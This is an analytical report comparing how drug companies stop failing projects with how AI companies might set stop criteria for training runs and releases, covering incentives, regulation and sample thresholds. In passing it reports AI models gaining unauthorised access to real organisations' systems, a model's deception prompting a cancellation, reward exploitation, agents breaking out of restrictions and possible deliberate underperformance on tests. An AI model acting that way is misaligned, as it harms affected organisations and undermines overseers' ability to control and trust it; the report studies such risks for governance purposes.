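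GSK research chief Hal Barron told a conference in 2018, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge* reports that GSK and AstraZeneca were adjusting their incentives for advancing drugs, but gives no details. By then, GSK had ended or handed to partners 65 drug programmes in about a year and a half. That figure doesn't show that the incentives worked, partly because Barron had only recently arrived, and AstraZeneca's Mene Pangalos observed that new managers often drop the projects they inherit.

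Harvard Business Review describes two unnamed companies outside the drug industry that reported better results. A semiconductor manufacturer changed its rewards to encourage fast failure based on evidence. A chemicals company first introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines, but its failure rate did not improve because skilled champions always found the numbers they needed. It did better after it began recruiting truth-seeking people for early projects and success-seeking people for later ones. The article gives no figures for either company. Still, the chemicals company's experience with reviews is consistent with what happened at Lafarge, where believers in a project also judged whether it had met its criteria.

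### The drugs that an early stop would have lost

Some of the most successful medicines looked like failures at first. *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* (ipsvirus, 2015), a post on a Chinese virology forum, reproduces Peck and colleagues' seven steps with a sharp commentary on them. The first animal test of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, showed no effect. The antidepressant Prozac failed its first Phase II trial, and the first proton-pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) tested in humans was too toxic. The commentary raises the question of whether the companies should have killed all three. According to the commentary, if leading experts chose the ten projects that most deserved to end, their list would look embarrassing a decade later.

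Harvard Business Review also lists Prozac, Lilly's own drug, among the blockbusters that were nearly canceled. Like Essilor's Varilux lens, these drugs show that an early test can be wrong about a very valuable product, but not that persistence usually succeeds.

In an invented example, a company has 100 drug candidates, ten of which would work. Each drug that works is worth $1 billion, and full development costs $100 million per candidate. An early test costs $5 million per candidate and passes 80% of the drugs that would work and 30% of those that would not. If the company also rewards teams for stopping, the teams give up whenever a result is unclear, and the pass rates fall to 50% and 10%.

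| Approach | Candidates fully developed | Drugs that work | Success rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early test | 100 | 10 | 10% | $0 |
| Early test | 35 | 8 | 23% | $4.0 billion |
| Early test and a reward for stopping | 14 | 5 | 36% | $3.1 billion |

The early test is a good investment even though it eliminates two drugs that would have worked. Adding the reward for stopping projects raises the success rate further but makes the company $900 million poorer. A company that judged the reward by the success rate, the figure that AstraZeneca and Chorus both publicised, would conclude that the reward was working.

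The answer also depends on how valuable the lost drugs are. If each working drug were worth $3 billion instead of $1 billion, losing two of them would cancel out everything the early test saved. A few blockbusters earn much of the drug industry's profit, so a company needs to be most careful about stopping projects with the largest possible payoff.

Roy Vagelos, who ran Merck for many years, is cited on both sides of this argument. The Chinese commentary cites his view that the secret of new drugs is to spend a lot of money on very few projects. Harvard Business Review quotes him complaining in 1994 that people become so afraid of failing that they never run the critical experiment. The two views are compatible, since a company can stay committed to an idea and still insist on testing it properly.

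Chorus tried to reduce both errors by giving credit for information instead of for stopping. The unit got as much credit for an experiment that rescued a drug like 4AB as for one that ended a drug like X32. Its staff had no later role to protect, and they did not gain by ending as many drugs as possible. Chorus also looked at molecules that others had rejected, which gave Lilly a chance to find its false stops. Few gates include such a review, because most companies review only the projects that are still running.

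Selling an abandoned drug can also reduce the harm of stopping it by mistake. Chorus kept all its data on a molecule in one place, which made the molecule easier to offer to another company. One of its drugs, meant to improve thinking and memory, passed the unit's tests but not convincingly enough for Lilly's main research organisation, so Lilly put it up for sale. If Lilly was wrong about that drug, patients might still have got it from another company.

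### Few direct comparisons of the remedies

Research offers a company little help in deciding whether a separate unit, new rewards or training in how to avoid bias would work best. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022 and divided the remedies into two kinds. Debiasing uses training, warnings or feedback to try to improve how people think. Choice architecture changes how a decision is structured or how people see the information, so that the less biased option becomes easier to choose.

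Of the 100 experiments, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. None directly compared the two approaches. Both approaches reduced biases of every type that Fasolo and colleagues examined, and some of the effects lasted. One computer game that combined training with feedback still reduced several biases up to three months later. Arkes and Blumer, by contrast, found that economics students who had studied sunk costs were no better at ignoring them. The game may have worked better because it let people practise and showed them their mistakes.

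The review may overstate how well the remedies work, because it covered only journals with above-average influence, and journals tend to prefer experiments that worked. Half the experiments took place in laboratories, including 23 of the 32 on debiasing. Only two of the 100 involved group decisions, although a committee usually decides whether a drug continues. Training one person to consider the opposite view may do little if that person then meets with a persuasive champion and a senior manager who has already decided.

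## Why stopping pays a drug company more reliably than an AI company

Drug companies adopted stricter questions, separate testing units and new rewards mainly to avoid spending money on drugs that would not work. Stopping work on such a drug usually saves the company money, so its shareholders also want it stopped. An unsafe AI model, however, may work well and sell, so a company that judged it without bias might still release it.

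Most drugs fail. In Conter and Ion's (2025) sample, 20.8% of the drugs that entered Phase I won approval, and the pass rates that Schuhmacher and colleagues cited imply only 8%. By contrast, a frontier model that finishes training can usually do something customers will pay for.

The last stage of drug development is the most expensive. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of $15.2 million for a Phase I trial, $23.5 million for Phase II and $86.3 million for Phase III, in year-2000 dollars. A company that stops after Phase II has spent about $39 million and avoids a Phase III trial that would cost more than twice as much. An AI company has paid for most of its model before it learns how dangerous the model is, so stopping saves it little.

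### Adding harm to the continuation rule

The continuation rule compares pV − C, what the company expects to gain by finishing, with A, the value of its best alternative. Let q be the chance that a release seriously harms people outside the company, H the size of that harm in money, and s the share of the harm that the company counts. The company should then continue, by its own lights, if

pV − C − sqH > A

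Lawsuits, fines and lost customers make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, and its staff may care about the rest. But s, the share of the harm that the company weighs in its decisions, is usually below 1, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm.

Suppose a model needs another $100 million and has a 90% chance of commercial success, worth $2 billion. It also has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, perhaps by helping someone carry out a huge cyberattack. Stopping would earn the company nothing. Before counting harm, the release is worth $1.7 billion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society loses $0.3 billion. A company that counts only a tenth of the harm subtracts $0.2 billion and expects to gain $1.5 billion.

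This company would go ahead with the release even if nobody there were biased. If a champion had persuaded everyone that the chance of harm was 0.5%, the company would expect to gain $1.65 billion. Correcting that chance to 2% would lower the expected gain to $1.5 billion, and the company would still release. If it counted 10% of the harm (s = 0.1), it would stop only if the chance of harm (q) exceeded 17%. With q at 2%, it would have to count more than 85% of the harm before it stopped.

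The company would also spend too little on safety. If $300 million of extra safeguards halved the risk, society would be $700 million better off, enough to make the release worthwhile overall. But the company would count only $100 million of the benefit, so it would lose $200 million by paying for the safeguards.

The example treats V as the whole benefit to society. If users gained $500 million beyond what they paid, society would have a net gain of $200 million even without the safeguards. If most customers would otherwise have bought an equally good and safer model from a rival, society would lose more than $300 million.

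Drug companies can face the same conflict. Merck's painkiller Vioxx worked and earned about $2.5 billion in 2003. The company withdrew it in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. But a regulator looks for harm before a drug goes on sale, which changes how much the company can expect to earn by continuing. Suppose a regulator had a 95% chance of spotting the danger in the invented model and refusing to approve it, after the company had spent the last $100 million. The chance of commercial success would fall from 90% to 4.5%. The company would expect to lose about $20 million by continuing, so it would stop out of self-interest, even though it still counted only a tenth of the harm.

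### What authorities can stop before and after release

American and European authorities have much weaker powers over AI models than over drugs. The table compares AI with drugs in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs.

| Stage | Drugs in the US | AI models in the US | AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The FDA can halt human trials | No dedicated power | Mostly outside the AI Act |
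| Release | The company needs FDA approval | Voluntary reviews | No approval needed, but the European Commission can urgently block a model over an apparent breach |
| After release | The FDA can withdraw approval | No dedicated power | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that ignores the request |

American reviews of AI models are voluntary, including the cyber reviews set up by a June executive order (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The government already had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House reviewed a draft framework for vetting models before release but did not plan to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: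 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Companies may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework amounts to licensing that Congress never authorized, because the president can decide when companies release their models. The government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, which makes that argument more plausible. Informal pressure can stop a dangerous model, but a company has little reason to change its tests to meet a standard it cannot read in advance.

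Members of Congress have proposed giving the government formal powers to intervene. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft bill that would let the government block certain releases and let companies challenge the decision in court. In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a developer over an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. A model with a 2% chance of disaster at some unknown date might not count as an emergency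 under either bill.

The EU has gone further by allowing the European Commission, under Article 93 of its AI Act, to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company ignores the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, the same amount the company in the example expects to gain. The fine would cancel out that gain only if the company were certain to pay it.

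*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission act before a release, by keeping a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the AI Act. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the company's employees have. Because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks, releasing a dangerous model with poor safeguards would probably count as a breach. But the Commission has to find the problem itself, whereas a drug company has to convince the regulator that its drug is safe and effective.

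These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, so it probably gives the Commission no power to stop a training run. Apollo Research argues that the Act may apply once a company deploys a system internally. Even a successful block would apply only in the EU, so the company could still release the model elsewhere.

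### Tests, feedback and speed

Drug companies and regulators have had decades to agree on what a trial should measure. In Phase II cancer trials, a key measure is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Even so, Guedj and Scharfstein note that reasonable people often interpret the same trial differently.

AI companies have fewer agreed measures than drug companies do. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and most existing standards were written for narrower systems. They also consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the instructions and tools people give it. A drug company can test one molecule on one disease at a known dose, while an AI company has to judge a model that people will use for purposes the testers never considered.

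Drugs also tend to harm people one at a time, which gives the company some warning. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1,000 people over a year and doctors report only a tenth of the cases. The company would have 50 reports by the middle of the year, and withdrawing the drug then would prevent about half the harm. An AI catastrophe might come without such warning. A company that released 20 models, each with a 2% chance of causing one, would have a 67% chance of seeing none, and could then easily conclude that its tests were working.

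An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers faster than a drug company can recall pills from pharmacies. That helps with harm that builds up gradually, but not with a single disaster or with stolen copies of the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand.

AI companies also have much less time to decide. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, the median time from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase II was 18 months, and it took another 17 months to start Phase III. OpenAI replaced the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months. If a model sells steadily for six months before a better one replaces it, a two-month delay costs a third of its sales. For a drug with ten years of steady sales before its patent expires, the same delay costs less than 2%. Delaying a release for an extra safety test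 therefore costs an AI company a much larger share of its product's sales.

### Companies with nothing else to work on

A company with many projects can stop one and move its staff to another. Guedj and Scharfstein tested whether this makes a difference by comparing 139 cancer drugs from established companies with 96 from early-stage ones. They counted a company as early-stage if its revenue was $30 million or less, and most of these companies had only one or two drugs in development.

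The early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for the established companies. But tumours shrank in only about 6% of their Phase II patients, half the rate in the established companies' trials. Only 13.6% of the drugs they had moved to Phase II went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 34.9% for the established companies.

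Guedj and Scharfstein think managers of one-drug companies keep developing the drug because they would lose their jobs, or the value of their specialised knowledge, if they stopped. In their version of the continuation rule, they add this private benefit to what the company gains by continuing. Top managers at an established company may also enjoy running projects, but they have less reason to prefer one drug over another. The term for private benefit could equally represent excessive optimism, and the results cannot separate the two.

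Plenty of cash seemed to make the problem worse. Early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash moved 31 of their 41 drugs to Phase II, and only one of the 31 reached Phase III within three years. Companies with less cash moved 28 of 55 to Phase II, and seven of those reached Phase III. A company short of cash had to persuade outside investors that the next trial was worth paying for.

Small companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the seven they launched sold less than those of established companies. This is evidence against the idea that small companies advance more drugs because they are taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. Established companies may be better at running trials because they have more experience, but that would not explain why the richer newcomers did so much worse than the poorer ones. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects,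 emphasises that companies choose which drugs to test partly for commercial reasons. Small and established companies may therefore have started with drugs of different quality.

An AI company that depends on one line of models resembles an early-stage drug company in some decisions but not others. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it was more like an established company dropping one of many drugs. Ending the whole line would be more like a small company giving up its only drug. By this reasoning, Google should find it easier to stop than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it also has search and advertising businesses. There seems to be no public evidence on whether Google does find it easier.

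Investors are also less likely to restrain an AI company. In the drug study, investors apparently helped by refusing to fund drugs that probably would not work. An investor looking at the invented model would see a 90% chance of success and want it released. A shortage of cash could make the company release it sooner.

### When a rival may go ahead anyway

Competition gives AI companies another reason not to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the fear that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its position among the leading developers without making the world any safer. Drug companies also compete, but when one drops a dangerous drug, a less careful rival cannot simply take its customers, because the rival also needs approval.

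The argument that a rival would release a similar model anyway is weaker than it looks if the rival's model would be equally good and equally dangerous. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival would replace the hypothetical model with an identical one at the same cost. Stopping would then save society $60 million on average instead of $300 million. It would still be worth doing, because the rival would replace the lost benefits as well as the prevented harm. People who use this argument sometimes treat the harm as inevitable but credit their own company with all the benefits.

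A less careful rival makes the argument much stronger. If the rival's model had a 3% chance of causing the same disaster and was certain to replace the company's model, stopping would leave society $1 billion worse off. This assumes that releasing the safer model would keep the more dangerous one off the market. If both companies released their models, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 5%, and the safer company would have added to the danger.

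Rivals can learn from a company that stops. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used data from 1997 to 2014 to study how drug companies with projects in Phase II responded when a competitor dropped a drug. If the competitor's drug used the same technology for the same disease, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project. If it used the same technology for a different disease, they became 18% more likely to do so. If it used a different technology for the same disease, there was no effect on average. Krieger's checks suggest that these results don't simply reflect similar drugs failing at the same time for the same reason.

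AI companies can also learn from each other's bad news. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident.

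However, the drug companies in Krieger's study learned that their own products might fail, which gave them a selfish reason to stop. News that a model is dangerous gives a rival AI company a weaker reason. If a rival with the same figures as the invented company learned that its chance of causing a disaster was 10% instead of 2%, it would still expect to gain $700 million by releasing the model. Disclosure would help it choose better safeguards, but would not be enough to make it stop.

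Companies can also take steps that cost them little of their competitive advantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to disclose facts such as who has the power to stop a model. These disclosures reveal nothing about how the model works and do not require anyone to slow down. Larger steps would require rivals to check each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. A law that applied to every company would go further, because no company could win customers by skipping the safety review.

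### Where the comparison holds

The drug industry's experience applies best to what happens inside a company, where promoting people for launching models works much like AstraZeneca's former practice of giving staff credit for advancing molecules. Teams in both industries can also explain away a bad test result or withhold bad news. Their errors differ in that a drug's champion overstates p, the chance that the drug will work, while a model's champion may also understate q, the chance that the model will cause harm.

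The drug industry's remedies should work best for faults that hurt a model's own customers, such as the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI company benefits from rewarding staff who report such a fault early, just as a drug company benefits from rewarding staff who report early that a drug does not work.

When the harm falls on outsiders, the company needs both an accurate estimate of the risk and a decision-maker who takes the harm seriously. With the invented model, a decision-maker who counted all the harm would stop the release if the risk, q, were above 1.7%. The true risk is 2%, but that person would approve the release if the team reported 1%. Someone who counted only a tenth of the harm would approve it even if the team reported the true figure.

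## Setting stop criteria before a training run or release

Writing stop criteria before a training run starts weakens the influence of both sunk costs and advocacy. At that point the company has spent little on the run, and nobody knows how the model will do in tests. An advocate for the model who wants a lenient threshold has to defend it on general grounds, without knowing whether the model will pass. Once the results arrive, the same person has months of work to protect and knows which thresholds the model would pass.

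The rule should account for the fall in remaining costs as the run proceeds. The hypothetical model in the previous section had a 90% chance of earning $2 billion and some chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If the whole run costs $1 billion, someone who counts all the harm should start it only if the chance of disaster is below 0.8%. With $100 million left to spend, the same person should continue if the chance is below 1.7%. The company can calculate both figures on the first day, so it can write a threshold for each gate in advance.

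### A sample rule for one run

Suppose a company plans 60 days of reinforcement learning on a model that may turn out to be good at hacking. Before starting, it writes this rule:

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | On day 20, testers give the model one attempt at breaking into each of 100 simulated company networks, with the best tools available |
| Threshold | The run continues if the model breaks into four networks or fewer, which is strong evidence that its true success rate is below 10% |
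| Uncertain results | With 5 to 15 break-ins, the run pauses while testers try 200 new networks, once only. It resumes if the total is 21 or fewer out of 300. Signs that the model is underperforming on purpose count as a failure |
| Deadline | Testers report by day 25 |
| Default | The run pauses on day 25 if the results are missing. After a failure, it stays paused until the company has installed safeguards it listed in advance |
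| Who may change the rule | The board's safety committee, in writing. It can tighten the rule at any time, but a looser rule applies only to the next run |

Suppose the model breaks into six of 100 networks. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.5%, so the run pauses. Without a written rule, the model's champion could point out that 6% is well below 10%, and a committee might agree to continue. Testers then try 200 more networks, and the model breaks into 12. The observed rate is still 6%, but 18 successes in 300 attempts make a true rate above 9% unlikely, so training resumes.

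The first test is deliberately strict. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail it 37% of the time but would almost always pass the second, so a false alarm usually causes only a delay. By the earlier estimate for 100,000 idle chips, a week's delay would cost about $34 million. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% has at most about a 7% chance of getting through both tests, and every further retest would give it another chance to pass.

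Stopping by default matters most when the tests run late. Without that default, a team can keep training before it has finished testing, and the delay helps whoever is advocating for the model. The limit on changing the test matters when someone finds a fault in it after seeing the result. If the fault is real, the limit will make the company stop unnecessarily. The company accepts that risk because people look much harder for faults in a test that their model has failed.

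### What happened when executives used such rules

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways of getting senior executives to drop a failing product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the managers continued with the product, depending on the condition. In a control group, 27 of 41 dropped it. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information for the later decision also chose to drop it.

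Giving the executives better information did not help much, nor did asking them at the launch to commit to a stopping rule of their own. The two most effective methods were bringing in a new decision-maker and, marginally behind, committing the executives to a predetermined rule. Neither brought the executives down to the control group's level. The difference between the two kinds of rule matters for AI companies because a team that writes its own stop criteria resembles the executives who wrote their own rules, which had little effect.

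Biyalogorsky and colleagues looked for the cause in a similar exercise with 142 business students and mid-level managers. A company had spent $2.5 million on machinery for a new truck valve. Two years later, an unfixable production problem had kept the valve's market share low, and selling the machinery would bring in more than continuing. Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, while others had only given their boss an anonymous opinion. Of the 130 who had thought the launch worthwhile, 68 chose to continue.

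Having made the launch decision had no significant effect on whether participants continued once the researchers accounted for their beliefs about the product's prospects. People continued because they had started with high hopes and did not lower them enough. This suggests that a champion can bias reviewers who have no earlier decision to defend by making them optimistic before the evidence comes in. A rule that fixes in advance how much a bad result counts should help, provided the optimists have not set it.

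However, a stopping rule that people are free to ignore can make them more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave the valve case to 128 business students and told some of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. The product's share then fell from 25.25% to 23.75%. Of the students who knew about the minimum, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of those who did not. Among students who had played no part in the launch, the figures were 68.8% and 35.5%. Liang thinks students treated the minimum as a goal that looked within reach and paid less attention to the product's much higher original target.

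In a harsher version, the rule was to end the project if its share fell below 10%, and it fell to 9.5%. 60% of the students with the rule continued, compared with 43% of those without it, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Students in a classroom risk nothing by breaking a rule, so executives might behave differently. But people will argue about a narrow miss. The sample rule pauses the run automatically, so nobody has to decide whether 9.5% is close enough to 10%.

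### How gates can keep a project alive

Companies introduce gates to commit a little money at a time, but the gates can encourage people to continue. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson divided money among its projects. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly disprove a team's business case. Later they could have checked it, but by then people were focused on finishing and less interested in updating the case. When someone revised a case downwards, the project attracted more attention within the company, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in data from a second company.

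The effect of attention is the most surprising of these findings. Perhaps senior managers who hear that a project is in trouble send help, and then want that help to succeed. The same patterns could occur at an AI company. Small early models cannot disprove a claim that the large one will be safe, a team close to launch has little time to revise its risk estimate, and the company may respond to a worrying test by assigning safety staff whose job is to make the release possible. A company could require a new written risk estimate at every gate and pause any project that lacks one.

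Surveys suggest that stop criteria work best when combined with other management practices. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that companies that drop product ideas during development tend to fund projects in steps, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for ending projects efficiently. They also run more projects, so they have an obvious place to spend the money from a cancelled one.

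*The Effect of Staged Project Management on Product Innovation*, a survey of Japanese firms, found that those managing research in stages were more likely to launch new products. Among these firms, setting milestones for stop decisions did not correlate with innovation, but giving researchers feedback from the reviews did. This is a reason not to expect much from milestones alone. However, stop criteria are meant to prevent waste or harm, and a measure of new products would not show whether they had.

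### Thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its new protections, but gives no pass mark. Several of the reported results compare Astra with the previous model. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour triggered roughly half as many serious warnings as Sol's.

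A comparison like this can show that a model has become worse, and it helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cannot show that the better model is safe enough. A new model that causes half as many serious incidents per task may still cause too many, especially if staff give it more than twice as many tasks.

Companies' frameworks mostly define capability thresholds in words. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking refers to "many" well-defended systems without saying how many. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, but gave all twelve less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many frameworks therefore describe how to compare the risk with a limit, but define that limit only with a word such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify, in measurable terms, what level safeguards must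 reach when a dangerous ability reaches a given level, with a margin for error.

Companies can reasonably leave numbers out of a framework meant to last for years, because models improve so fast that a test can become useless within months, and a score depends heavily on the tools the model has. Neither problem justifies leaving numbers out of the criteria for a single run. The framework can describe the harm in words, and the company can choose the test and the number shortly before training starts.

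### Changing the thresholds afterwards

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest, from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained that the company had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular use) and had left this out of its list of changes.

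The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. In its 2026 rewrite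 of the policy, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one that depends on competitors.

The companies argue that if a rival has already created a danger, they lose influence and protect nobody by holding back. They also wrote their first rules with little experience, and some of those rules were probably wrong. Stelling and colleagues reply that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time. If two companies take turns accepting 10% more risk than the other has just accepted, after ten turns they are accepting 2.6 times the original risk. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rivals would prevent this if it compared itself with them honestly.

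Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a concession to a champion. The timing of a change helps them judge, because a company has a motive to find a rule unreasonable when a finished model is about to fail it. A change made between models may reflect what the company has learned from experience. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its change in May 2025, but the timing made them hard to trust.

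### What small training runs can predict

A company could apply some of its criteria earlier, by testing small models before it pays for a large one. The Harvard Business Review article on Chorus, Lilly's unit for testing drugs cheaply, gives a rule of thumb for when a separate early stage makes sense. About 20–40% of projects should pass the early stage, 70–90% of those should then succeed, and the late stage should cost 5 to 50 times as much per project as the early one. Drug development fits, with a pass rate of about 20%, a later success rate of about 70% and a late stage that costs around ten times as much.

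An early stage saves money if the share of projects it stops is larger than its cost as a share of the late stage's cost. Suppose the early stage costs $10 million per project and the late stage $100 million. Taking 100 projects straight to the late stage costs $10 billion. Adding an early stage that passes 20 of them lowers the total to $3 billion, but one that passes 95 raises it to $10.5 billion. According to the article, an early stage may do little more than slow things down in industries with high success rates, such as software.

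AI companies meet the conditions when they choose research ideas, because they can try many designs in small runs and use only a few. Whole frontier models fit the conditions poorly, since most finished models work well enough to sell. The case for an early safety stage therefore rests on preventing harm. If $20 million of small runs could halve a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, they would prevent $1 billion of harm on average. Whether small runs could reduce the risk this much depends on how well small models predict the dangers of large ones.

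Developers can predict some aspects of a large model's performance very well from smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how accurately it would predict text, and models trained with at most a thousandth to forecast its success on a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

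An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how testers measure it. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. A small model that gets each step right half the time will complete the attack in about one attempt in 1,000, which looks harmless. At 80% per step, the success rate is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Testers who score each step separately could notice the danger much earlier.

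Small runs give less warning about how a model will behave. Claude Mythos Preview learned to exploit its reward during reinforcement learning, and some faults appear only in tasks that take hours or days, which small models cannot do. A company should therefore treat a dangerous result in a small model as a reason not to start the large run, but it should still run every test on the large model even if the small one appears safe.

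### Forecasts that someone checks

Before the run, the team could also write down how likely it thinks the model is to cross each threshold. The drug company GSK requires a forecast of this kind, called the probability of pharmacological success. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, define it as the probability that most patients will get enough of the drug's intended effect while few face a safety risk.

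The team first specifies how strong the effect must be, how much exposure is safe, and what share of patients must meet each condition. It then uses laboratory and animal data to simulate, for example, 500 groups of 1,000 patients. Uncertain quantities, such as the drug's strength in humans, vary between groups. If 350 of the 500 groups meet every condition, the probability of success is 70%.

In one case, GSK had to choose between two compounds for a brain disease. Blocking the drug's target in the brain might help patients, but blocking more than 90% of it elsewhere had damaged the lungs and kidneys of animals. For a compound to qualify, the team had to estimate that at least 80% of patients would get the right balance of blocking between the brain and the rest of the body, and that fewer than 5% would exceed the 90% level. Chen and colleagues, who work at GSK and the research contractor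 Parexel, report that GSK now expects an estimate like this at every early decision point.

A champion can still influence the answer. As Chen and colleagues point out, a team that understates its uncertainty will probably overstate the drug's chance of success. Scoring the team's forecasts can expose this. If a team at an AI company forecasts test results, the company can score those forecasts even for a model it later stops, an advantage drug companies lack.

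Suppose a team says before each of ten tests that its model has a 90% chance of staying below the threshold, and the model does so six times. The team's average squared error, the measure described earlier for drug forecasts, is 0.33. Someone who had said 60% each time would have scored 0.24, and lower is better. Reviewers would then know to discount the team's next 90% forecast. The method works less well for disasters, the risk that matters most, because a company may release many models before it learns whether it underestimated the chance of one.

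### A limit based on perplexity

Competition can undermine any threshold that a company sets only for itself. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is the measure favoured by their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

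To calculate it, testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

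The measure has advantages as a stop criterion. Testers can calculate it at any checkpoint, even before the model can follow instructions. It usually changes smoothly, and OpenAI predicted it for GPT-4 from small runs. Companies could therefore agree on a number and know roughly when a run would reach it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

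OpenAI's results support the first of these objections. Astra scored far higher on one benchmark with a more powerful harness, although a harness doesn't change a model's perplexity. A company could also train a model to predict the test text badly without making it less capable. And if a company that had reached its limit moved its computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it would be expanding a stage of training in which agents have already broken out of their restrictions.

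Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model exceeds human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next word less well than even small language models of the time. Models passed people on this measure years before they could do most human jobs, so companies would have to base stop criteria on some other comparison.

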